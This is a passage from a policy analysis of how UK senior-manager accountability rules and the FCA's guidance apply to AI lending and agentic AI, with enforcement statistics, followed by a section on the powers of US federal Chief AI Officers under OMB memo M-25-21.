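In the first three roles a person still makes the decision, so a senior manager can supervise AI-assisted staff much as they would other staff. An approver sees only what the AI has prepared, and an observer may learn of a decision after it has affected the customer. Mills adds that models can be opaque and that their performance can drift as customers and products change. The regulator might then be unable to tell who was responsible in practice, and the person responsible on paper might be unable to exercise control.

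Mills says that accountability remains clear even for observers but becomes "harder to exercise". This is the gap between formal and real authority. After a bank hands lending decisions to an AI agent, a statement of responsibilities can still identify the head of lending, but it does not give that person a way to know what the agent is doing.

Mills arguably overstates the strain. No head of lending at a large bank approves every loan personally. Senior managers have always set limits for other people, monitored results and stepped in when something went wrong, and the reasonable-steps test already judges how well they do this. But an AI agent is harder to oversee than a team of clerks. Clerks can explain why they refused an applicant, while an agent may not be able to, and a supplier's update can cause an agent to start making the same mistake across many decisions at once.

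It can also be hard to tell which role a person has. Mills describes the consultant inconsistently. In one place the AI recommends and the person decides, while in another the AI leads and the person only gives guidance. The difference matters because the consultant stage is the last at which he considers the regime robust. The nurse's bank would probably say that its system recommended a refusal and a clerk decided. But the clerk had two minutes for each case, was given no reasons for the score and needed a supervisor's signature to overturn it, which made the role closer to an approver's. Mills warns that human oversight weakens when reviewers have too much work or too little information, or trust the AI too readily. A senior manager who relied on the bank's description would overestimate how much control there was.

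Firms may reach the later stages quickly. Mills cites surveys in which the share of respondents trialling or using AI agents rose from almost none to more than half in two years, although most uses were narrow and under human oversight. He also cites research that measures software tasks by how long they would take a person. The length of task that leading models could complete in about half of attempts rose from around four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. Even so, he expects few parts of financial services to become fully autonomous.

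Skadden's *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) summarises Mills's recommendations to the FCA. The regulator should track how far firms move towards autonomous systems and clarify what it expects of senior managers once several systems share a decision. Firms should monitor customers' results continuously to show that they are good, because a one-off test soon goes out of date. A senior manager would then often take reasonable steps in advance, such as limiting the size of loan an AI agent may approve or setting an alarm for a sudden rise in refusals.

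Mills thinks the problem could also ease. Future models may be less opaque, and better tools for checking models before and during use could help managers meet the test, including for models from outside suppliers. Respondents told him that clearer guidance on reasonable steps would make firms more confident about adopting autonomous AI. This fits the claim that uncertainty is holding some uses back, but both come from people who would welcome more certainty.

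Mills also defends personal accountability as a way to curb reckless growth. A firm racing to adopt AI might pursue "growth at all costs" and treat fines as a business expense. An executive who could personally lose money, or the right to work in the industry, has a reason to slow down. The argument is plausible, but Mills offers no evidence that the regime has restrained firms in this way. It also depends on managers believing that regulators will act, and so on how often regulators punish anyone.

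### The FCA's guidance in October and November 2026

The FCA published its examples of good and poor practice on 19 October, within the committee's deadline. It drew them from its supervision of firms, contact with the industry and AI testing schemes. According to a Latham & Watkins summary on LawFuel, the guidance covers the treatment of customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience (a firm's ability to keep services running). Latham & Watkins advises firms to compare each use of AI with the examples and be ready to show how they meet the FCA's expectations.

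O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*, reports that the regulator sees a risk of firms depending too much on their AI suppliers. In the TSB case, the PRA similarly faulted Abarca for relying too heavily on a supplier's word. Examples of good practice are not rules, so a manager does not commit misconduct merely by departing from them. But the regulators ask what a competent manager would have known at the time, so anyone who approves a vendor's system from now on will find it hard to claim they did not know about this risk.

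David Rundle's complaint in Investment Week that the findings do little to clarify what the FCA expects therefore matters in practice. Latham & Watkins note that firms had welcomed the FCA's refusal to write special rules for AI but struggled to apply the existing ones to new situations. Examples help most when a firm's situation resembles one of them. The head of credit cannot learn from them how many wrongful refusals she may tolerate or how large a sample she should check, and any general number would suit some firms badly. The FCA could still work through a case from beginning to end, showing how it would assess the manager's conduct.

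The reasonable-steps standard may soon be tested. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports warnings from lawyers that the FCA is preparing to use supervision and enforcement against failings it has detected at more than 200 firms. A published decision against a manager would probably clarify what counts as reasonable steps more than further examples would.

On 24 November the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which is aimed at technology companies and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Albu reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026) that the FCA's main concern is agents that go beyond providing information to move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale. Firms have to work out which of these activities need the FCA's authorisation and whether their own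 systems are resilient enough.

Professional Adviser reports that senior managers at regulated firms remain responsible for tasks they hand to an AI agent. This follows from the conduct rules, because the rule on delegation concerns passing responsibilities to a suitable person, and an AI agent is not a person. A manager who lets an agent arrange loans therefore appears to remain answerable for the controls on it, as for any other system in the department.

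The effect on technology companies could be larger. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) points out that they could come under financial regulation as their products become able to arrange borrowing or invest on a consumer's behalf. Most companies that need authorisation for such activities are also subject to the SMCR. Technology companies that were would have to name senior managers, and the FCA could then question someone at the company that built the agent. A vendor that only sells a scoring model to a bank would ordinarily remain outside the regime, so this extension would not have helped the nurse.

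### A tool that fails in one case out of 20

The reasonable-steps standard leaves much open. Suppose a lender uses an AI tool that reaches the usual outcome faster in 95% of loan applications and fails badly in the other 5%. The tool handles 10,000 applications a month, so it treats 500 applicants badly each month. The FCA investigates the senior manager who approved the tool.

The manager's defence would begin with the burden of proof, because under the duty of responsibility the FCA must first establish that the lender broke a rule. The 500 bad decisions alone do not prove this. The FCA's Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, but it does not guarantee one to every customer. The lender's staff made mistakes too. If they had treated 700 applicants a month just as badly, the tool would be an improvement, and most applicants would also get their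 answer sooner.

She would then point to the steps she took, such as having the tool tested on past applications, sending doubtful cases to experienced staff and arranging weekly checks of refusals. If she also had the power to switch the tool off and had recorded why she considered the remaining risk acceptable, the FCA would struggle to show that a competent manager would have done more, even if her judgement proved wrong.

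The FCA would first reply that the 95% figure measures how often the tool agrees with the usual outcome, which may itself be wrong, and doesn't measure how serious the disagreements are. A slightly high interest rate and the refusal of a loan that someone needs to get to work would each count as one disagreement. The failures may also fall mostly on one group, such as people who have recently moved house. An average across all applicants would not show this, and a manager who looked only at the average would not have understood the risk she was accepting.

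Failures this frequent are also easy to find if a reviewer can recognise them. A random sample of 100 decisions has a 99.4% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) and will contain five on average. A manager who approved the tool without such a check would struggle to argue that she could not have known. A manager who saw five bad decisions in the sample and approved the tool anyway, with nothing in place to catch the rest, would be in a worse position. The tool's speed would also count against her, because it lets a lender make more bad decisions before anyone reacts.

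The case against her is stronger if the failures could have been found before the launch than if the tool passed a proper test and began to fail only after a vendor update. After a proper test, her approval would have been reasonable, but the duty of responsibility also covers steps to stop a breach from continuing. The FCA would want to know whether the contract obliged the vendor to announce updates, when the weekly checks first showed a problem and how long she took to act on it.

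## How often named managers are punished, and what the UK regime has changed

Few senior managers have had to defend themselves under the UK regime. In the regime's first six years, the FCA closed 24 investigations into senior managers, and only two ended in a fine or public censure. No published case against a senior manager appears to have concerned AI. Any effect on how firms use AI would therefore come from the threat of punishment, or from what firms and supervisors do before anything goes wrong.

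### What can happen to a manager

The regulators can fine a senior manager, censure them publicly or ban them from regulated work. They can also withdraw or suspend a manager's approval, or attach conditions to it. Some cases end in an undertaking, a written promise to do or not do something.

Other penalties come from employers. A bank or insurer that hires a senior manager must ask previous employers for references covering the person's conduct over the past six years. The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) reports that firms were nervous about hiring anyone whose reference contained an adverse comment. The PRA wondered whether some firms were using references too punitively. A former employer's comment could damage a career more than a fine, and the employer does not have to prove its case to a tribunal first.

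Banks must also defer part of their most senior staff's variable pay so that they can withhold it if problems emerge later. They may also be able to claw back money they have already paid. Between 2014 and 2018, firms reported nearly 400 serious incidents that led them to cut someone's variable pay. But the pay rules predate the SMCR, and the PRA could not show that the regime had made cuts larger or more frequent.

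A firm that disciplines someone for breaking the conduct rules must notify the regulators. In about four and a half years, the PRA received 16 such notifications about senior managers and 104 about certified staff. Senior managers as a group held around 7,850 functions. The PRA called the numbers of notifications modest. They look low beside the 400 pay incidents, although the periods differ and an incident need not involve a breach of the conduct rules. Some firms may prefer to cut a bonus without recording a breach.

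### The record since 2016

The FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers on 28 March 2022, according to its reply to a freedom-of-information request (*Reference Case Number* FOI8715). It had opened 71 since March 2016. Of the 24 it had closed, two ended in a fine or public censure, one in a ban, one in an undertaking and 20 without formal action. Those 20 include cases with too little evidence and cases the FCA handled in another way, such as through supervision.

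A later FCA reply, *Reference Case Number* FOI11771, includes figures into 2024. The FCA then had 23 open investigations into senior managers, only one of them opened that year. Since January 2022 it had fined or censured two senior managers, banned none and closed 28 cases without formal action. Together, the two replies suggest that about 45 of 51 cases, or nearly nine in ten, ended without formal action. The total is approximate because the numbers of cases opened, closed and still open do not quite add up across the replies.

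New cases then increased. The law firm Ashurst reports that the FCA began investigating 45 individuals between November 2024 and July 2025, including seven senior managers, three of them chief executives. Latham & Watkins' *Impactful Deterrence and Doing the Right Thing* (2026) describes a regulator that brings fewer cases and chooses those most likely to succeed quickly.

The best-known cases concern Jes Staley, a former chief executive of Barclays. In 2018 the FCA and PRA fined him £642,430 for how he responded to a whistleblower's letter. The second case was about a letter, approved by Staley, in which Barclays told the FCA that he did not have a close relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein and that their contact had ended well before he joined the bank. The FCA obtained hundreds of emails, which showed that Staley had called Epstein one of his "most cherished" friends and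 that the two were in contact in the days before Barclays announced Staley's appointment.

The FCA decided to fine Jes Staley £1.8 million and ban him from senior posts in financial services. The Upper Tribunal agreed in June 2025 that he had acted recklessly and without integrity, and it upheld the ban. According to the FCA's *Upper Tribunal upholds Jes Staley ban* (2025), the tribunal cut the fine to £1.1 million because Barclays had since decided to withhold deferred shares he might have received.

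Both cases concerned Staley's own conduct, not whether he had supervised a department properly. The FCA's case against Carlos Fuenmayor, the chief executive of BancTrust, also concerned his own conduct. The FCA decided to fine him £99,600 for allegedly failing to disclose a US investigation and sanction, and a freeze on his Venezuelan bank accounts. Simmons & Simmons report that he had taken the case to the Upper Tribunal by July 2026. Stephenson Harwood's *FCA Decision Notice in the case of Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor* describes the case as part of a trend of action against senior managers who fail to disclose important information.

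Findings about reasonable steps are rarer. After fining Carlos Abarca over the TSB migration, the PRA fined Iain Hunter, the former chief executive of Wyelands Bank, £118,808 in January 2024, and he promised never to take another regulated role. Wyelands belonged to a group of companies called the GFG Alliance, and banks must limit how much they lend to connected borrowers. The PRA found that Hunter had not taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank identified and controlled the risks of lending to connected borrowers. Until March 2019 he had not made clear who was responsible for working out which borrowers were connected. JD Supra's *Former chief executive of bank fined* counts this as only the third successful action against a senior manager for breaking the conduct rules, and the second about reasonable steps.

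An AI case would probably resemble Hunter's or Abarca's more than Staley's. The head of credit in the nurse's case has not lied to anyone, so to punish her the FCA would have to establish what a competent head of credit would have done about the loan model. That is harder than comparing a letter with a set of emails, as the FCA did in Staley's case.

The FCA's list of the main issue in each of its 23 open investigations had no category for AI. Three investigations were about systems and controls, and three were about senior managers' failings. A case about a faulty model could have fallen into either category, so the list does not rule out an unpublished investigation involving AI.

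Naming a manager makes it easier to decide whom to investigate, but regulators can also punish people who are not approved senior managers. The PRA (2025) fined Jay Hambro, a non-executive director of Wyelands who did not have that approval, £72,000 for breaking the general rule on skill, care and diligence. Among other things, he had not made enough inquiries about £10 million of new capital that came indirectly from a loan the bank itself had made. His fine was close to Abarca's £81,620.

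### Who pays, and how much

Firms face far larger fines than people do. Abarca's fine was about 0.4% of the £18.9 million that the PRA fined TSB. City AM's *Former boss of Gupta-linked Wyelands Bank fined over breaches* reports that the PRA would have fined Wyelands more than £8.5 million, about 70 times what Hunter paid, but censured the bank instead.

The FCA's *Enforcement data* shows a similar gap. In the financial year 2025/26, the FCA fined 18 individuals a total of £7.0 million, an average of about £390,000, and seven firms a total of £122.0 million, an average of about £17.4 million. The individuals were not all senior managers, and some had done much worse than supervise badly. For example, early in 2026 Simmons & Simmons reported a fine of more than £2 million on a financial adviser who had dishonestly arranged prohibited commissions. A manager's fine for failing to test an AI system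 would probably be closer to Hunter's than to the £390,000 average.

Comparing amounts in pounds understates how much a personal fine hurts. Abarca's came to about 10% of his annual income even after the discount, and he could not pass it on to shareholders. The FCA's rules forbid a firm to pay a fine the FCA has imposed on a current or former employee or director. Firms also may not arrange insurance against such fines or claim on it. Insurance may cover a manager's legal defence, but she has to pay the fine herself. She might still ask for a higher salary before accepting a risky post.

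### What the threat is worth

Economists often treat deterrence as an expected cost, meaning the probability of a sanction multiplied by what the sanction would cost. For a senior manager, this cost includes lost earnings as well as the fine:

expected cost = probability of sanction × (fine + lost earnings)

In an example with invented numbers, the head of credit can skip a three-month test of the loan model, launch it on time and collect an extra £15,000 in bonus. Skipping the test adds one percentage point to the probability that a regulator will punish her. If punished, she would pay a £100,000 fine and lose £900,000 in future earnings because no other bank would give her a similar post. Her expected cost is 0.01 × £1,000,000, or £10,000. This is less than the bonus, so she skips the test if she cares only about money.

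Doubling the fine would raise the expected cost to £11,000, which would not change her decision. Doubling the probability would raise it to £20,000, and she would run the test. In this example, catching managers more often deters them more than raising the fine does, because most of the loss comes from the damage to her career. That damage varies a great deal, and a manager about to retire might lose little beyond the fine.

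The average senior manager is very unlikely to face formal action in a given year. The FCA's *FOI7231 response* (2020) counted 69,805 people approved for senior management functions in May 2020. The FCA opened 15 investigations into senior managers that year, or about one for every 4,700 people. If roughly one in eight or nine investigations ends in formal action, the annual probability is about one in 40,000. At that probability, a loss of £1 million has an expected cost of £25 a year.

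But most managers never preside over a serious failure, so this average is a poor guide to the risk for a manager whose AI system has just harmed thousands of customers. Her chance of being investigated is much higher, though there are too few AI cases to estimate it. The formula also leaves out the harm an investigation can do to someone the regulator never punishes. Of the 36 enforcement operations of all kinds that the FCA closed in 2025/26, 15 had lasted more than five years, and a manager under investigation for that long could find it difficult to get a new senior post.

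Managers also act on the risk they perceive, which may differ from the real one. The PRA's evaluation describes initial nervousness about the regime that faded as people became familiar with it. They may have learned, among other things, how rarely the regulators punished anyone.

### The case for a regime that rarely punishes

MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years* reports that the consultancy Bovill questioned whether the regime was effective. Bovill had found only 34 investigations and one fine by September 2020, when the regime covered almost 50,000 firms. The FCA's later figures show 52 investigations into senior managers by the end of that year, but this does not weaken the objection much, because few of those investigations led to sanctions either.

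Defenders reply that the regime works mainly through supervision, before any enforcement case begins. A&O Shearman's *New UK regulatory landscape enforcement and supervision shift* argues that more assertive supervision has more than made up for the fall in enforcement cases. For instance, supervisors can demand an attestation, in which a senior manager personally vouches that the firm has met a requirement or fixed a problem. The PRA likewise calls the regime "supervisory-led rather than enforcement-led". In its letters to firms after important meetings, it increasingly asks which senior manager will deal with each major risk. In a 2019 internal survey, about 70% of its supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account.

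This could matter for AI. Suppose a supervisor asked the home insurer who would make sure that its claims tool treated storm damage correctly, and by when. The head of claims would need to look at the rejections to give a sensible answer. Naming a manager in a statement of responsibilities would then have led someone to gather information without an investigation. An attestation alone guarantees much less, since Abarca relied on a supplier's letter when he signed one.

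It is hard to establish how often such requests happen, because the FCA's enforcement figures count only cases in which its specialist interventions team helped. Those figures include one attestation in 2025/26 and none the year before. During those two years, the FCA did not use its power to change a senior manager's approval without consent.

The approval process offers some support for the defence. In the year to September 2020, the PRA received 1,360 applications, of which firms withdrew 98. The PRA had never formally rejected a candidate. Some firms probably withdrew because they expected a rejection, while others may have changed their plans. The PRA regards the process as an effective screen, but it interviewed only about 5% of candidates.

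Regulators can approve a manager for a limited time or on conditions, but they have rarely done so. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards recommended this partly for candidates who still had to acquire a skill, and it could work well for AI. A regulator could approve a chief operations officer on condition that she learn how the bank tests its AI systems. In the regime's first four and a half years, banks and insurers received 24 time-limited approvals and no conditional ones. The regulators normally had to publish a notice, which put candidates off. According to Simmons & Simmons, the 2026 Bill would let a firm request limits or conditions without triggering the formal notices.

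### Whether managers behave differently

The PRA's evaluation is the most detailed official attempt to find out what the UK regime has changed. PRA staff reviewed regulatory data, surveyed supervisors and interviewed practitioners and advisers. Early in 2020 they sent a voluntary questionnaire to 140 banks and insurers of different sizes, and 120 replied. One part went to the senior manager who oversaw the regime's implementation at each firm, and the other to the team that carried it out.

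Among these senior managers, 94% said the regime had improved behaviour in the industry, and 83% saw improvements in their own working practices and those of close colleagues. Firms gave examples such as better handovers between executives and clearer responsibilities for boards.

In *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, Reid objects that the sample covered less than 10% of about 1,500 regulated firms. That is a minor weakness, since 120 replies from a balanced sample can represent a larger group fairly well. Two other problems are more serious. The respondents were judging a regime they had implemented themselves, and they were answering their own regulator. The PRA acknowledges the second problem. The survey can show that firms accepted the regime and which parts they found useful, but not that their managers took fewer bad risks.

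An earlier FCA review has a similar limit. Worksmart's *FCA's SMCR Stocktake Report* describes interviews with 45 people at 15 banking firms, and with trade associations and supervisors. Interviews can show how managers think the regime changed their decisions, but not what they would have decided without it.

The Banking Standards Board, an industry body, asked bank employees each year whether senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. This is better evidence than executives' opinions of themselves, because employees have less reason to praise the regime. But the group of employees surveyed changed over the period, and other reforms and the passing of the financial crisis could also explain the rise.

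The UK government also reported a consensus in responses to its 2023 call for evidence that the accountability framework was positive, though respondents complained about delays and paperwork. Many wanted some jobs, including algorithmic trading roles, removed from certification because they did not consider those jobs a material risk to the firm. The Association of Financial Mutuals' *AFM response to PRA and FCA on SMCR* (2023), sent to the regulators' parallel review, supported the regime's aims and opposed wholesale change. This support carries some weight because it comes from organisations that bear the costs. But respondents chose whether to take part, and established firms may like a regime they have already paid to set up. The consultation that followed in 2025 mainly asked how to reduce the burden, so its responses are even weaker evidence of whether conduct had improved.

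Researchers could run a stronger test by comparing losses, customer complaints or executive turnover at firms already covered by the regime with those at firms not yet covered. The PRA's evaluation made no such comparison. It is possible because the regime covered banks from March 2016, insurers fully from December 2018 and most other firms from December 2019. Banks and insurers differ in many ways, so a study would need to check that their results had been moving in parallel before the regime covered banks.

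Half the firms surveyed thought the regime had made the industry more averse to risk, which could mean more careful testing of AI or fewer useful projects. Most said the regime had not made senior posts hard to fill, but a few struggled to recruit chief operations officers and chief risk officers, whose very broad responsibilities include much of the responsibility for AI at a bank. Some people also told the PRA that it was hard to attract candidates from information technology and digital services, partly because other employers wanted them too. Candidates with that background would be better able to question a vendor about its model.

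## What US federal Chief AI Officers can decide

US federal agencies must have a Chief AI Officer (CAIO), whereas UK regulators decided that firms did not need an executive for AI. The officer can personally decide to let a pilot project go ahead, exempt a system from a safeguard, or apply the safeguards to a system that a colleague had left out. On most other matters the officer advises, coordinates or reports. The government encourages agencies to let someone closer to the work accept the risk of using a particular system.

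### From one administration to the next

The chief information officer of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, became its acting chief AI officer in December 2023 (OPM, 2024), about five weeks after President Biden's Executive Order 14110 called for such officers. In March 2024, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency management, set out the officers' duties in a memorandum known as M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management* (OMB, 2024). The memorandum made them primarily responsible, on behalf of the agency head, for carrying out its requirements.

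President Trump revoked Biden's order soon after returning to office in January 2025 but kept the CAIO post. On 3 April, OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), and told each agency to retain or designate a CAIO within 60 days. MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, noted that the new policy closely followed the old one. A White House fact sheet, *Eliminating Barriers for Federal Artificial Intelligence Use and Procurement*, newly described the officers as "change agents and AI advocates" and contrasted this role with "overseeing layers of bureaucracy".

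The new memorandum changed the powers of Chief AI Officers (CAIOs). In 2024, only the CAIO could decide that a system on OMB's list of presumptively risky uses did not need the safeguards. Now another "appropriate agency official" can decide this and notify the CAIO. OMB also no longer requires that AI, as opposed to data or IT in general, be a primary part of the CAIO's job at the largest agencies. CAIOs still oversee compliance, but their listed duties no longer include setting up controls to keep the agency from using non-compliant AI.

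Two later OMB memoranda relate to the officers' work but do not replace M-25-21. M-26-04, from December 2025, requires agencies to apply principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality to the AI they buy, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*. M-26-10, from March 2026, makes chief information officers more accountable for their agencies' technology, according to Crowell & Moring's *OMB Issues New Policy on Federal IT Transparency and Acquisition Oversight* (2026). That could matter for AI because some chief information officers are also CAIOs.

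Federal law requires one of the officers' tasks, the annual inventory of AI uses. But OMB cites only executive orders as the basis for the post itself, so a president could reshape or abolish it without Congress.

### What the officer decides and what others decide

M-25-21 applies its strictest rules to high-impact AI. Agencies must test these systems before using them, assess their likely effects, monitor them and train their operators. They must also arrange suitable human oversight, offer the people affected a human review and an appeal where appropriate, and take feedback from users and the public. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they were following these minimum practices. The table shows the CAIO's role in these and other matters.

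| Matter | What the CAIO does | Type of role |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the hierarchy | Serves as senior adviser on AI to the head of the agency | Advises |
| Budget | Tells the agency head and the chief financial officer what resources the memorandum's requirements need | Advises |
| Inventory | Maintains the agency's list of AI uses | Reports |
| Classification | Sets the process, hears when a colleague rules a presumed use out, and can classify any use as high-impact | Decides, but mainly to bring systems in |
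| Minimum practices | Sets up processes for review and monitoring, and oversees compliance | Oversees |
| Pilots | Certifies that a small, temporary trial may proceed without all the minimum practices | Decides |
| Waivers | Excuses a system from one or more practices, renews the waiver each year or revokes it | Decides, then reports to OMB |
| Governance board | Serves as vice-chair under the deputy secretary | Advises and coordinates |
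| Stopping a non-compliant system | Shares the agency's responsibility for stopping it | No explicit personal power |

A CAIO's rank gives access to senior people but not control over their departments. At the roughly two dozen largest agencies, the CAIO must belong to the senior executive ranks or their equivalent. At other agencies, the minimum is grade 14 on the federal pay scale, one grade lower than in 2024. All CAIOs must be senior enough to deal regularly with the deputy secretary or an equivalent official.

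Waivers are the officer's strongest power, and the only one in the table that OMB forbids the officer to delegate. To waive a practice, the officer must find in writing that following it would increase risks overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The finding must rest on an assessment of the particular system, and the officer must report it to OMB within 30 days. This standard uses the same words as the one it replaced in M-24-10, although *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) describes it as more permissive. The exemption for pilots did loosen the rules, because M-24-10 had no such exemption, as Langevin points out.

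The power to stop a system is less clear. M-25-21 requires an agency to discontinue a high-impact use that does not meet the minimum practices, but it does not specify who gives the order. A CAIO can make a system subject to those practices by revoking its waiver or classifying it as high-impact. If the executive who runs the programme then refuses to act, the CAIO needs the backing of someone more senior, most obviously the deputy secretary, who chairs the governance board at the largest agencies. Under the 2024 rules the full board had to meet at least twice a year, but M-25-21 sets no minimum.

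### Who accepts the risk

OMB requires agencies to let trained and accountable officials "at the lowest appropriate level" accept the risks of using AI. It encourages agencies to choose officials who already answer for the results the AI is supposed to help achieve. At a benefits agency, that official would probably be a manager in charge of the benefit, not the CAIO.

Under M-25-21, the person who accepts the risk of an AI use must sign its impact assessment. They must also receive comments from an independent reviewer within the agency who did not help develop the system. The reviewer can point out gaps but has no veto. The earlier memo, M-24-10, did not require a signature accepting the risk. It barred agencies from using AI whose benefits did not meaningfully outweigh its risks, while M-25-21 leaves more of that judgement to the person who signs.

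The signature is in some ways more precise than a UK statement of responsibilities, because it connects a person to one system instead of a whole department. It also makes it difficult for the signatory to claim later that they weren't told of the reviewer's concerns. But the agency may never share the signatory's name. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists every field in the inventory, and none is for the name of the person who accepted the risk. One field is for an email address, which agencies may replace with a general enquiries address in the public version. OMB would have to ask the agency for the assessment to find out who signed, whereas a UK supervisor can look up which senior manager to question.

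A good reason to delegate the decision is that a manager who runs a benefit knows what a wrongful refusal does to a claimant. A central officer with hundreds of systems to follow would often have to approve whatever the manager proposed anyway. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, delegation can bring formal authority closer to real authority. But the same manager may be under pressure to clear a backlog. A junior manager may also lack the money for further testing, or the standing to tell a deputy secretary that a favoured project has to wait.

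### A benefits-screening tool

A hypothetical example shows who decides at each stage. A federal housing agency wants an AI tool to check whether tenants still qualify for rental assistance. The tool compares tenants' declared income with payroll records and recommends ending assistance when the two differ.

OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it is a principal basis for deciding whether someone keeps a benefit. The director of the rental programme argues that this tool is not high-impact, because caseworkers make the final decision. She records her reasons and notifies the CAIO. If he did not object, the minimum practices would not apply, but he objects and classifies the tool as high-impact.

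The director then asks to try the tool in one city for three months. The CAIO has to certify the pilot, and he agrees. During the trial, the agency applies the minimum practices where it can and lets tenants opt out when possible.

After the pilot, staff complete the impact assessment, and an independent reviewer warns that the tool sometimes confuses people with similar names. The director reads the warning and accepts the risk by signing the assessment. The CAIO set up the review process, but M-25-21 does not require his approval of the result.

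The director also wants to skip the caseworkers' training so that the tool can start before winter. Only the CAIO can waive that requirement. He refuses because he does not think a few days of training would seriously obstruct the agency's work. He adds the tool to the inventory, which only records decisions already made.

In the spring a caseworker follows the tool's recommendation and ends a tenant's assistance, but the tool has credited the tenant with another woman's wages. If monitoring shows that the same error has affected many tenants, the agency must fix it or stop using the tool. The director can probably stop the tool's use because she runs the programme. The CAIO can argue that the tool no longer complies and take the dispute to the governance board, but he may not be able to switch it off himself.

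The CAIO affected this case by rejecting the director's classification. If he had filed her notice without reading it, she could have launched the tool without an impact assessment, an independent review or a signature accepting the risk.

### How classification decides whether the safeguards apply

AI in federal hiring raises the same question as the rental tool. On 27 August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) advised agencies on when AI in hiring counts as high-impact. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), OPM urges agencies to adopt more AI in hiring and gives its view of how M-25-21 applies to common uses.

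OMB lists screening job applicants among the purposes for which AI is presumed to be high-impact. But OPM considers AI that checks résumés against minimum qualifications to be typically outside the definition if an official examines the application and decides independently. The official must justify the decision from the applicant's documents, not from the AI's summary. If officials just approve what the AI produces, the use is high-impact even if the formal procedure includes a human review.

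Suppose two agencies buy the same screening tool. At one, an official opens every application, compares it with the job's requirements and records why the applicant does or does not qualify. At the other, an official approves the tool's weekly list of rejections. Under OPM's reasoning, only the second agency has to follow the minimum practices.

OPM's test is sensible in one respect, because it looks at what officials do rather than whether someone clicked "approve". It is harder to apply before anyone has used the tool, when an agency can only describe how it expects its officials to work. Officials may read every application in the first month but only the summaries by the sixth. Monitoring could reveal this change, but it is one of the practices the classification exempts the agency from.

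OPM provides some protection against that. As a condition for résumé screening, it requires agencies to check the AI's accuracy by sampling, and its model form commits an agency to revisit the classification if audits show that the reviews are not working. Other hiring laws still apply, including those on veterans' preference and disability. But agencies do not have to use the model form, and OPM acknowledges that M-25-21 prevails if the two conflict.

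The form has a space for the name and title of the official who determines whether the safeguards apply. In hiring, that could be a human resources executive who wants to fill posts faster. The CAIO receives the document and can overrule the determination, but M-25-21 does not require the CAIO to approve it first.

OPM's *Hey Siri Hire a Federal Employee* puts the average time to hire at 87 days and describes agencies as "overly cautious" in interpreting the high-impact standard. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that a tool can strongly influence an outcome without being subject to the safeguards. His most striking example was AI that summarises and assesses candidates.

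An agency wastes effort if it takes the same precautions when drafting a job advertisement with AI as when using AI to reject an applicant. But an AI summary of an application can affect a decision without being its main justification, for instance by leaving out experience that would have made an official consider the applicant more carefully. The minimum practices would require the agency to test for such omissions before using the tool.

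### What agencies have declared

Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). That total excludes the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that agencies classified 445 of the uses, or 12.3%, as high-impact. In 2024, they placed 351 uses, or 16.5%, in the categories that the high-impact label replaced.

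Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years. Agencies kept 175 of the previously flagged uses under the safeguards and moved 32 out, which suggests a fair amount of continuity. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision, so the outcome often depends on how an agency interprets "principal basis."

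FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies judged a further 110 uses not to be high-impact, although they fell into one of OMB's presumptively high-impact categories. That is about a quarter of the number agencies declared high-impact. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether AI is a principal basis for a decision. She thought it would be much easier to ask whether the AI was part of the decision at all. That test would cover more systems, including some that hardly affect the result, so agencies would need a way to exclude trivial uses.

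Documentation is also incomplete. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact systems in use lacked some required information about how the agency was managing the risk. An agency may have tested a system but left the field empty, and the figure may not reflect corrections that agencies made around the April deadline. But neither OMB nor the public can tell from an empty field whether the CAIO's oversight is working.

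FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes how 28 agencies responded to that deadline. The Department of Veterans Affairs completed the risk fields for its 90 high-impact systems in use and moved four others back to development or retired them. The Environmental Protection Agency was using one high-impact system that did not meet all the requirements. NASA told FedScoop that its single high-impact system had the proper guardrails, but its own inventory showed that the independent review was incomplete.

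Some agencies changed a system's classification instead. The Department of Energy reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools at a national laboratory as not high-impact. That may have been correct, since office software can do little that affects the public. The Department of Homeland Security had not published an update by the time of FedScoop's report. Its high-impact systems include an app that agents use to photograph people and try to identify them by matching their biometric data.

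### Waivers, late plans and the people in the posts

Chief AI Officers have apparently made little use of their strongest power, which is to grant waivers. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* found no agency that acknowledged granting a waiver in its 2025 compliance plan. By April 2026, FedScoop had identified one waiver, for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The Department of Energy's Chief AI Officer had waived the tool's independent review, although the department did not need a waiver because it had classified the tool as not high-impact.

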